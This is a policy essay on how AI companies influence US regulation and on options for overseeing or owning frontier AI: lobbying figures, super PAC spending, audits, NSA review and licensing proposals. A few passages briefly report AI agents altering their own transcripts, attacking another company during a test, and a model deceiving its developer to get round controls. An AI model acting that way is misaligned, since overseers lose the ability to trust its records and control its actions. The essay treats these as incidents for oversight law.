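Companies can influence a decision long before anyone drafts a law, by shaping which problems officials worry about and which solutions seem normal. Political scientists call this agenda-setting. For example, AI companies often tell officials that regulation would help China win. They also publish their own safety policies, which then become the obvious models for legislation. Even a sensible policy leaves out whatever the company preferred not to discuss.

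Control of technical information gives companies another advantage. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about a new flight-control system on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft had crashed by then, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would also depend on companies for technical information. OpenAI's June blueprint for federal AI law would have CAISI, the government's testing centre, develop measures of AI self-improvement with the companies and rely on the companies' own data. In a line-by-line review of the blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warns that whoever defines such a measure defines what counts as dangerous, so companies could shape a strict-looking law by helping to design its tests.

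People also move between government and industry, which critics call the revolving door. One expert in the 2024 study recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. That doesn't prove the aide got Microsoft the extra seat. The subtler danger is that an official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it without being asked.

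The government also depends on a few suppliers. Sitaraman and Pascal argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that decades of contracting out technical work have weakened the government's technical abilities, so it struggles to judge what it buys. An agency that can't replace a model will hesitate to punish the company that makes it. For example, the White House still wanted to work with Anthropic on Mythos during the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

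### What experts said in 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They asked which channels mattered most in American AI policy:

| Channel | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academics, for example through research funding | 10 |
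| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence they had.

The counts measure what experts noticed, not how much each channel changed policy. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they left out anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also showed interviewees a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The study is also old for this subject. The first large AI campaign fund started 18 months after the interviews, so donations would probably rank higher now.

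Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed in a newer study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, which counts 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The most common are attempts to shape the debate and to get around existing law. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* adds that some public officials own shares in companies they regulate. But the 249 instances include violations of laws such as copyright and privacy, and a company that breaks a law has not necessarily changed what the government does. Many attempts at influence also fail.

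### Lobbying and election money in 2026

Federal law makes companies report what they spend on lobbying. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the figures from the filings for the third quarter. Adding the half-year totals in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives nine-month figures for Anthropic and OpenAI:

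| Company | July–September 2026 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | $6.04 million |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | $5.64 million |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | $3.75 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent a record amount on lobbying in the third quarter. The $7.5 million in Infobae's headline comes from a watchdog group and is higher than the sum of the filings because the companies use different accounting methods. Nvidia's spending has risen most steeply, from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae. Anthropic also started small, reporting at least $50,000 for the third quarter of 2023, the year it first registered to lobby, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Older technology companies still spend more. Google regularly reports over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US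 lobbying spending records*, though much of that is unrelated to AI.

These sums show how much companies spent on lobbying but not what the spending achieved. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a lobbying filing doesn't even reveal whether a company supported or opposed each part of a bill it lists.

The industry spent far more on elections, funding both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules and has backing from Anthropic and Amodei.

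*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that an independent tracker counted $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. Most of it came before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit) gives higher totals, with more than $63 million for Public First, by its own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. It is unclear why the totals differ so much.

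Some of the money is hard to classify. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic forbade spending its gifts on elections. That condition may not make much difference, because a group that gets money for its other work can spend more of what other donors give on campaigns.

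The spending bought less than the totals suggest. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many were in safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 won. Leading the Future's allies put $4.8 million into the Senate race in South Carolina, normally a safe Republican state, and their candidate lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In October even Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

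A fund can influence legislators without winning most of its races. Leading the Future spent over $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million to help him, but he lost the Democratic primary in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, but Bores's defeat might still make other state legislators hesitate to sponsor similar bills.

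### Does industry support for a law mean capture?

Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, is a useful test because companies fought it. The bill would have made AI companies publish safety plans and disclose major incidents, and would have banned the release of "high-risk models" (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Leading the Future said the bill would slow American progress and help China. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a softer version, which cut the maximum fine for repeated violations from $30 million to $3 million.

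Policy therefore moved toward what the industry wanted. To show that this was capture, one would also have to show that the higher fines were better for the public and that Hochul would have kept them without industry pressure. Companies oppose bad rules as well as good ones, so their opposition is only weak evidence that a rule is good.

Six months later, OpenAI proposed using the RAISE Act and similar laws in California and Illinois as the foundation of a federal law. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies like to turn their existing practices into law because it costs them little and forces competitors to do the same. The public partly shares the companies' interest in such a law, because a company can drop a voluntary policy whenever it likes, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

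The rest of OpenAI's proposal gives more reason for suspicion, because it would override those state laws without letting federal testers block a release. Khan warns that Congress could remove working state laws years before the federal tests are ready. Anthropic has much the same commercial interests but wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, so informed developers don't all agree that OpenAI's weaker version is the practical choice. However, a single national rule would have real advantages, and so far this is only a proposal. The case for calling it capture would be much stronger if Congress enacted the override without working federal tests.

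We can therefore infer little from a company's support for a law without knowing what the law would require of the company and what the company would get in return. Support for politicians is similarly hard to interpret. Leading the Future backed Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote a draft federal AI bill, as one of its "proven legislative champions", according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Donors often choose politicians who already agree with them, so this backing does not show that the money changed his bill.

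### Would licensing shut out small developers?

The oldest theory of capture, which the economist George Stigler published in 1971, predicts that established companies will ask for strict rules to keep out competitors. Requiring a licence for frontier models could keep competitors out even if nobody intended it. If the tests, audits and lawyers cost $20 million, they would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 40% to a $50 million one. A 90-day wait for approval would also hurt a startup with one product more than a company that can keep selling its previous model. Khan describes audits and tests as a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches just as it enters the frontier.

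A high threshold avoids most of this, because a company that can't afford a billion-dollar training run wouldn't need a licence. But training gets cheaper, so a threshold set as a fixed amount of computing will eventually catch small developers whose models are no longer near the frontier. The regulator would have to keep raising the threshold or base it on what models can do. The regulator could also pay for the tests itself.

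There is little evidence that AI companies have sought rules to limit competition. Only three of the 17 interviews in the 2024 study discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One expert thought developers were not yet interested in regulatory barriers because they had not turned their models into successful businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since done so. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers. It also warns about pressure from other groups whose interests AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and universities.

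Developers of open models have a more serious problem, because they can't monitor a model's use or recall it once its weights are public. A licence that required either would ban open models altogether, and Americans could still download Chinese ones. A regulator could instead test an open model on the assumption that users will remove its safeguards, and refuse a licence only if the model is dangerous without them. Some open models would fail where equally capable closed models passed. That difference can reflect a real danger, but companies that sell closed models would profit from it, so they have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

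### Refusing to regulate can also be capture

Most of the experts in the 2024 study worried less about excessive rules than about weak rules or none. If companies persuade a government not to regulate them when the public needs protection, that meets the definition of capture, as does a licence designed to keep out competitors. Concern that companies might capture a licensing office is therefore also a reason to ask whether they have already captured the decision not to create one.

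Current federal policy is close to what Leading the Future wants: no licensing, a voluntary accord and a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in this election cycle, mainly to Republicans. But Trump may simply believe that regulation would make America lose the race with China. The government's treatment of Anthropic is also evidence that the industry as a whole does not control the government, although the government could still favour particular companies. The public evidence is consistent with both capture and sincere conviction.

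The industry isn't united against rules, either. Public First spends money to support stricter ones, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, was wrong to tell reporters that "all the money" is on the side of no regulation. But a large part of the money for stricter rules comes from an AI company, so a victory for that side wouldn't necessarily benefit the public.

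### Remedies and what they cost

A regulator needs money that the companies don't control. Khan estimates that Obernolte's draft bill implies roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, about ten times its current budget. Congress could raise this from taxes or from fees on developers. Fees spare taxpayers, but an agency that depends on fees may be reluctant to slow down the companies that pay them. Annual funding from Congress avoids that problem but makes it easier for politicians to underfund the agency.

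The money should go mainly to expert staff, who could check the companies' claims instead of relying on them. The government could also test models itself rather than certify private auditors whom the developers pay. Khan thinks government testing is practical because there are only about five frontier developers. Salaries would cost a lot, and most people with the right experience work for those developers.

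When the government hires from AI companies, it makes the revolving door worse, so reformers want cooling-off periods before officials can work for companies they regulated. Fortune reported in November that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as Army secretary. Federal law already bars senior officials from lobbying their former department for at least a year, but they can take the job and advise their new colleagues. A stricter ban would reduce this influence, but it would also deter engineers who want to spend two years in government and then return to the industry, unless the government paid them during the wait.

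Disclosure of meetings, donations and test methods is cheaper, but the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly doubted that it would be enough. Donors can also avoid disclosure. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the disclosure rules. Publishing test methods could also help companies train their models to pass the tests.

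If several overseers divide the work, companies have to win over more than one. Congress did something similar in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission because the agency both promoted nuclear power and policed it. CAISI could face the same conflict, since its new name includes innovation as well as standards. Having several overseers would mean duplicate tests, slower decisions and sometimes contradictory orders. They would also give less protection if they all hired from the same companies and used the same tests. State governments and Britain's AI Security Institute are useful because the president can't dismiss their staff. If Congress overrides the state laws and the White House keeps delaying the institute's access to new models, companies will need to persuade only the president, because most of the remaining overseers will answer to him.

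## How could the government oversee private developers?

A government that wants to oversee AI companies without owning them has five main tools. It can ask companies for promises, require them to disclose what they know, require them to hire outside auditors, test models itself, or require a licence to train or release a model. As of December 2026, the federal government relies mostly on promises. California already requires disclosure, and members of Congress and two leading companies have proposed versions of the stricter tools.

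### Voluntary commitments

Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from hacking into other systems
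2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The company still decides which auditor to hire and whether to release a model after a bad report. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord does not name a common auditor or a single way of testing. On 3 December the companies agreed with officials to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by the end of the month. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim for their board committees to meet by then. The Accord sets no penalty for missing these dates.

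Breaking the promises could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive their customers, and this might include a company that advertised its compliance with the Accord while ignoring it. But a promise of "robust internal controls" is so vague that a breach would be hard to prove. The signatories say "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", in a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

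The June order on advanced AI is also voluntary. It provides for a classified NSA test of a model's hacking ability and a review of up to 30 days. Developers face no penalty for refusing, and they can release the model whatever the NSA finds. According to the White House text, nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory licence or permit.

An earlier plan allowed more time. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the White House reportedly cut the review from 90 days to 30 after lobbying. The Next Web says the abandoned draft proposed mandatory testing, but Tech Policy Press says it too was voluntary and ruled out licensing, even though some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI".

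In practice, companies may find it hard to stay out. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates an extensive process for reviewing models before release. The order rules out licensing only under its section on frontier models. Ten days after Trump signed it, officials used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so a company might reasonably conclude that it is safer to volunteer.

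Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. If that is right, companies bear the burden of a licence without the usual protections, because the government has published neither the standard nor the framework for applying it. A company that feels pressed to delay a model has no formal refusal to appeal.

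### Mandatory disclosure

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety plan, and publish a report when they release a new model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, so a company that disputes a penalty can contest it in court.

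New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. OpenAI says these laws and Illinois's SB 315 share the same core requirements. In June, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology described the three as "recent and pending" laws, so they are at different stages.

Disclosure laws are relatively easy to write because many companies already publish similar documents. But each company writes its own safety plan, reports on its own compliance and decides what to black out as a trade secret. Khan suggests that companies also file an unredacted copy with a regulator, who could check what they blacked out. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

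Whether an incident-reporting law works can depend on how it defines an incident. A 2022 federal law required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, but Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable attack.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much the wording matters for AI. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would require reports of incidents "involving deployed models", which might leave out a break-in that happened during a test. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) covers models still in testing but counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own transcripts, but lawyers could argue about whether that met this definition.

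Federal agencies have since written a broader definition. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes ten voluntary practices that three agencies, including the NSA, published in October. The agencies define a control incident as AI agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. This definition would fit the Hugging Face case well. It would not cover a model that obeyed a criminal's instructions, so a reporting law would need a separate rule for misuse.

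### Required outside audits

The government could require developers to have their claims checked by outside auditors. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). OpenAI proposes an annual audit.

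What an auditor checks matters more than how often they check it. Under OpenAI's proposal, an auditor would check whether a company complies with safety requirements, including its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass easily. Under Anthropic's proposal, an evaluator would judge whether the company is right about how dangerous its models are. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish any disagreement. Developers would have to start working with an evaluator within six months of the law's passage.

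Companies would probably prefer lenient auditors. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about as much for consulting as for auditing, which gave Andersen a strong reason not to upset it. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate AI evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, at least when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators.

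Very few people are also qualified to do this work. Federal agencies use private assessors to check cloud computing services because there are too many for officials to check themselves. Khan wants Congress to consider government testing for frontier AI instead, because that reason hardly applies to a handful of developers.

### Mandatory government testing

OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to test the most capable models before release but would not let it block their release. The requirement would begin only once the centre had enough staff and expertise, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that lacked a recognized evaluation, which would give companies that want government business a reason to cooperate.

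Khan mainly objects that a company could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so a heavy workload at the centre would weaken the rule. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of automatically permitting release. She argues that publishing a warning and holding the company liable may be enough for most risks, but that neither can undo a catastrophe.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November, would go further. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the main steps:

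1. The Commerce Department writes rules for the models the bill covers.
2. Before releasing such a model, or deploying it after a substantial change, the developer gives the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and release plans.
3. The NSA has 30 days to look for help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It can take another 30 days if it needs them.
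4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace this review. But his bill has the same weakness as OpenAI's plan, since a developer may release a model if the government doesn't finish reviewing it in time. The NSA would also judge the model and decide what its developer must fix, and it has an interest in keeping some software flaws secret.

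### A licence to train or release

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's approval before it can go ahead, so a slow regulator delays the model instead of letting it through. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he supported creating an agency to license the most powerful AI systems and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety rules. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime under an independent body, but Congress did not adopt it. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint does not ask for licences.

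A regulator can use tests of a finished model to decide whether to license its release, but has to rely on forecasts when licensing training, because the model doesn't exist yet. It could ask how much computing the developer plans to use, what similar models can do, how the developer will protect the weights and what would make it stop training. Requiring a licence to train would let the government act before a model could escape or speed up AI research inside the company, though it would also stop some harmless training runs.

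Anthropic's proposal comes close to a licence without quite being one. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The government could seek to restrict their models on four grounds:

- The company has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
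- The evaluator was unqualified or not independent enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The remedies include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixes the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also suggests several ways to keep the agency from abusing these powers. The agency might have to sue and persuade a judge, or treat models with the same abilities alike and give the developer a fast appeal.

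Another of Anthropic's options would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, which would protect companies from officials with a grudge. But if a company and a good evaluator both mistakenly concluded that a model was safe, the agency could do nothing unless it found fault with the reports or the evaluator.

### One model under three regimes

Suppose a company finishes testing a new model and finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks, which the company's previous model could not do. The company adds filters against misuse and wants to release the new model that same day (day 0). Assume all the rules below cover the company and the model.

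| | Today's rules | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's plan, with court enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest release | Day 0 | After the company carries out the NSA's recommendations, or after day 30 or 60 if the review lapses | Day 0, with test results |
| Who could stop it | The company, or officials using some other law | The NSA, through its recommendations | A judge, if the agency sues |
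| How fast | Perhaps within a day | Before release | Within days in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months |
| If the government is slow | The model is already on sale | The company may release it | The model is already on sale |

Under today's rules, the company can offer the model to the NSA for up to 30 days or skip the review. It probably does not have to report the alarming test result to California, because nobody has been hurt and nobody has stolen the weights. To stop the release, officials would need another power, such as the export controls they used in June.

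Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA might take the full 60 days and then recommend that only security firms with verified identities get access to the model's strongest hacking abilities. If the company needed two weeks to build that system, the model would come out on day 74. If the company could not carry out a recommendation, it could not release the model, so the bill could give the NSA something close to a veto. A developer could probably ask a court to review the NSA's decision, but some of the evidence would be classified.

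Anthropic's plan has the strongest remedies of the company proposals, but it has no compulsory waiting period, so a developer could release a model along with a description of its tests. If the developer's evaluator later found a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency would have to go to court. One option is to let emergency restrictions take effect immediately and expire after a set period unless a judge upholds them. Otherwise, the model would stay on sale during the case. Judge Lin took 17 days to issue her first order after Anthropic sued the Pentagon, which was quick for a court.

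The American AI Security Act gives better protection than Anthropic's plan if the main danger is that criminals will copy or use the model in its first week, but Anthropic's plan handles risks that an evaluator discovers after release better. Congress could combine the two.

### Is aviation a good model?

Amodei compares his plan to aviation safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) won't let an airline carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the manufacturer has shown that the design meets published standards. For example, the structure must survive 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. The FAA can also ground aircraft already in use. When a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the agency grounded 171 of these planes the next day and let them fly again about three weeks later, after inspections.

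The comparison supports two features of Amodei's plan, testing before release and the power to act quickly afterwards. It also shows that approval doesn't guarantee safety, since the FAA had approved the 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes. But AI differs from aviation in several ways that would make a regulator's job harder:

- Engineers can calculate the load on a wing. Nobody knows how to calculate the worst thing an AI model will do, and testers may miss an ability that a clever user later finds.
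- An aircraft's design changes slowly after approval, while companies update models every few weeks or months.
- Grounded aircraft stay on the ground, whereas a thief can keep running a stolen copy of a model after its developer switches off the original.
- An aircraft usually can't hurt the public until it flies. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test.

A nuclear reactor is a better comparison on the last point, because it can harm people nearby before its owner sells any electricity. The owner needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before loading the fuel. Similarly, an AI company would need permission before training a model or using it internally. But unlike a reactor, which stays in one place for decades, a model can be copied and moved, so an AI regulator could not rely on watching a few known sites indefinitely.

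### Delay and unclear thresholds

The most common objection to mandatory testing is that it would slow American companies down. Sixty days of review is more than a quarter of a seven-month lead over China, but it would shorten that lead by less than 60 days because a company can keep improving its models while it waits to sell one. The company would still lose sales, and its customers would have to wait for a better product.

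The delay could also hurt people who need the model for defence. When a new model can find flaws in hospital software, patients may be safer if the hospital gets the model immediately. The June order partly deals with this by letting selected partners have a model early. A mandatory system could do the same, as long as officials didn't choose partners as a reward for political loyalty.

Frequent updates make the problem worse. If a company released ten versions a year and each needed a 30-day review, the reviews would take 300 days. OpenAI wants clear rules about when a new version needs another evaluation, and the American AI Security Act covers only substantial changes. A regulator could add a quick test of every update and require a full review only if dangerous abilities had increased or safeguards had weakened.

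Critics also object that nobody can say clearly which models are dangerous. The amount of computing is easy to count but a poor guide to what a model can do. If better algorithms halved the computing needed every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over three years. An equally dangerous model would then fall below California's threshold and only just reach Anthropic's. Anthropic's revenue and spending tests could also miss a small company with a very dangerous model.

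Thresholds based on a model's abilities avoid this but need good tests. Khan complains that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although several of the duties OpenAI proposes depend on the term. The NSA has a threshold for hacking ability but keeps it secret, so developers can't tell in advance whether their models will cross it.

A regulator could decide which models to test based on the amount of computing used to train them, then use the test results to decide what to do about each model. It could publish the level of ability that triggers restrictions while keeping the test questions secret. For example, it might restrict models that can break into a specified type of defended network without human help. Some results would still be borderline, and a developer should be able to have a second group of testers check them.

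### Should federal law override the states?

If Congress passed a federal regime, it would have to decide whether to override, or "preempt", the state laws. Technology companies have wanted preemption for years, mainly so that they can follow one set of rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The White House then tried other ways to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force against them and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC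 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The pressure can work even if the legal argument is weak. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. In Utah, a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. A House committee approved it unanimously, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

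The Great American AI Act would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia and 202 other state legislators also opposed the freeze, and he said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" at a debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

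Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the original version would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan published a summary on 19 November of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month. This kind of rule, which lawyers call a federal floor, may be hard to apply. A state law could require faster reports than the federal one but impose smaller fines, and someone would have to decide whether it was stricter overall.

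The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, argues that complying with different state rules is expensive, especially for small businesses. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That figure depends heavily on the association's own assumptions. Many of the 131 laws would remain in force under the FRONTIER Act, which deals with only three subjects, and few small businesses train models large enough for the Act to cover.

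OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws on frontier safety once a federal framework is in place. Anthropic says Congress should preempt them only if the federal law is at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's proposal, and only for the specific functions the federal law takes over. Anthropic's conditions are safer because they do more to prevent the gap Khan fears between the end of state laws and the start of working federal tests.

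None of these federal proposals is close to becoming law. The Great American AI Act is still a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless they pass first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, when Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so even a bill Trump was willing to sign would need some Republican support.

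## How could the government build or own frontier AI?

Audits, tests and licences all leave frontier models in private hands. Some people think this is the wrong arrangement for something so dangerous, or so profitable. They want the government to build models itself, take shares in the companies or take the companies over. Their proposals come in five main forms:

| Form | Ownership | Money | Daily control | Release decisions |
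|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI | The government owns some data centres and models alongside private ones | Taxpayers | Public employees | A public agency, for public models only |
| Minority stake | Private investors, with a small share for the government | Mostly investors and customers | The company's managers | The company, unless the government's shares carry a veto |
| Soft nationalization | Private investors | Investors and customers, plus government contracts | The company's managers, within limits that officials set | Increasingly, officials |
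| National project with contractors | The government owns the project's models and perhaps its data centres | Mostly taxpayers | Contractors, under a government director | The government |
| Full nationalization | The government | Taxpayers and customers | Officials, or managers they appoint | The government |

Ownership and control don't always go together. The government held no shares in Anthropic when it made the company withdraw two models in June 2026, and its one-tenth stake in Intel did not include a board seat.

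### Public AI

Public AI means computing, models and staff that a government funds and runs for public purposes. Sitaraman and Pascal divide the AI supply chain into four layers: hardware, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. They want the government to build more data centres, train models in them and organize public data for national security and other public work. Private companies would still operate, but under rules like those for public utilities, which stop a dominant supplier from abusing its position.

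Sitaraman and Pascal argue that relying on a few lightly regulated "national champions" is itself a security risk. They are responding to a common claim in Washington that the country must leave its leading AI companies alone or lose to China. They emphasize hiring expert government staff above all. One of their examples is the federal website for buying health insurance, which contractors built and which barely worked when it opened in 2013. A government with its own engineers could build useful systems that no company would find profitable, and could tell good bids from bad ones.

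In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim draws on an older precedent, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that still sells electricity. During the First World War the government began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to make an ingredient of explosives. Henry Ford bid for them in 1921 with enthusiastic public support, but Congress turned him down, and the site later became part of the Authority. Kim reports that some advocates now want public management of computing, electricity and data, and of AI models for national defence, code-breaking and nuclear fusion. The comparison leaves out the large recurring cost of staying at the frontier. A dam produces power for generations, but a frontier model is out of date within a year, so a public developer would have to keep paying for new ones.

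The closest the US government has come to building its own frontier AI is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. The Energy Department is linking its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform and using it to train specialized models for research. Argonne National Laboratory is to host two AI supercomputers with Nvidia and Oracle. Oak Ridge expected one new system in 2026 and another in 2028. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory is making a digital copy of its main fusion experiment.

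In December 2025 the department signed cooperation agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its scientists can use the companies' models. The mission does not build its own general-purpose model to rival Claude or GPT. Critics complain that the mission took money from other research, gave scientists six weeks to write proposals and skipped peer review.

Sitaraman and Pascal point to a smaller program, the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing and data. It was still a pilot when they wrote in 2024, and they did not consider it truly public because it relied partly on contributions from technology companies.

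Public AI would help security indirectly, by giving government testers better equipment and more practice. It would not stop a private company from releasing a dangerous model. A public laboratory could study safety on models somewhat behind the frontier for much less than it would cost to build the leading ones, though it would encounter some dangers only after the companies had.

### A minority stake

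In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake in the company, worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). Under the plan, other leading AI companies would give up equal stakes. A fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil money, would hold them all. The plan might need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether the other companies supported it.

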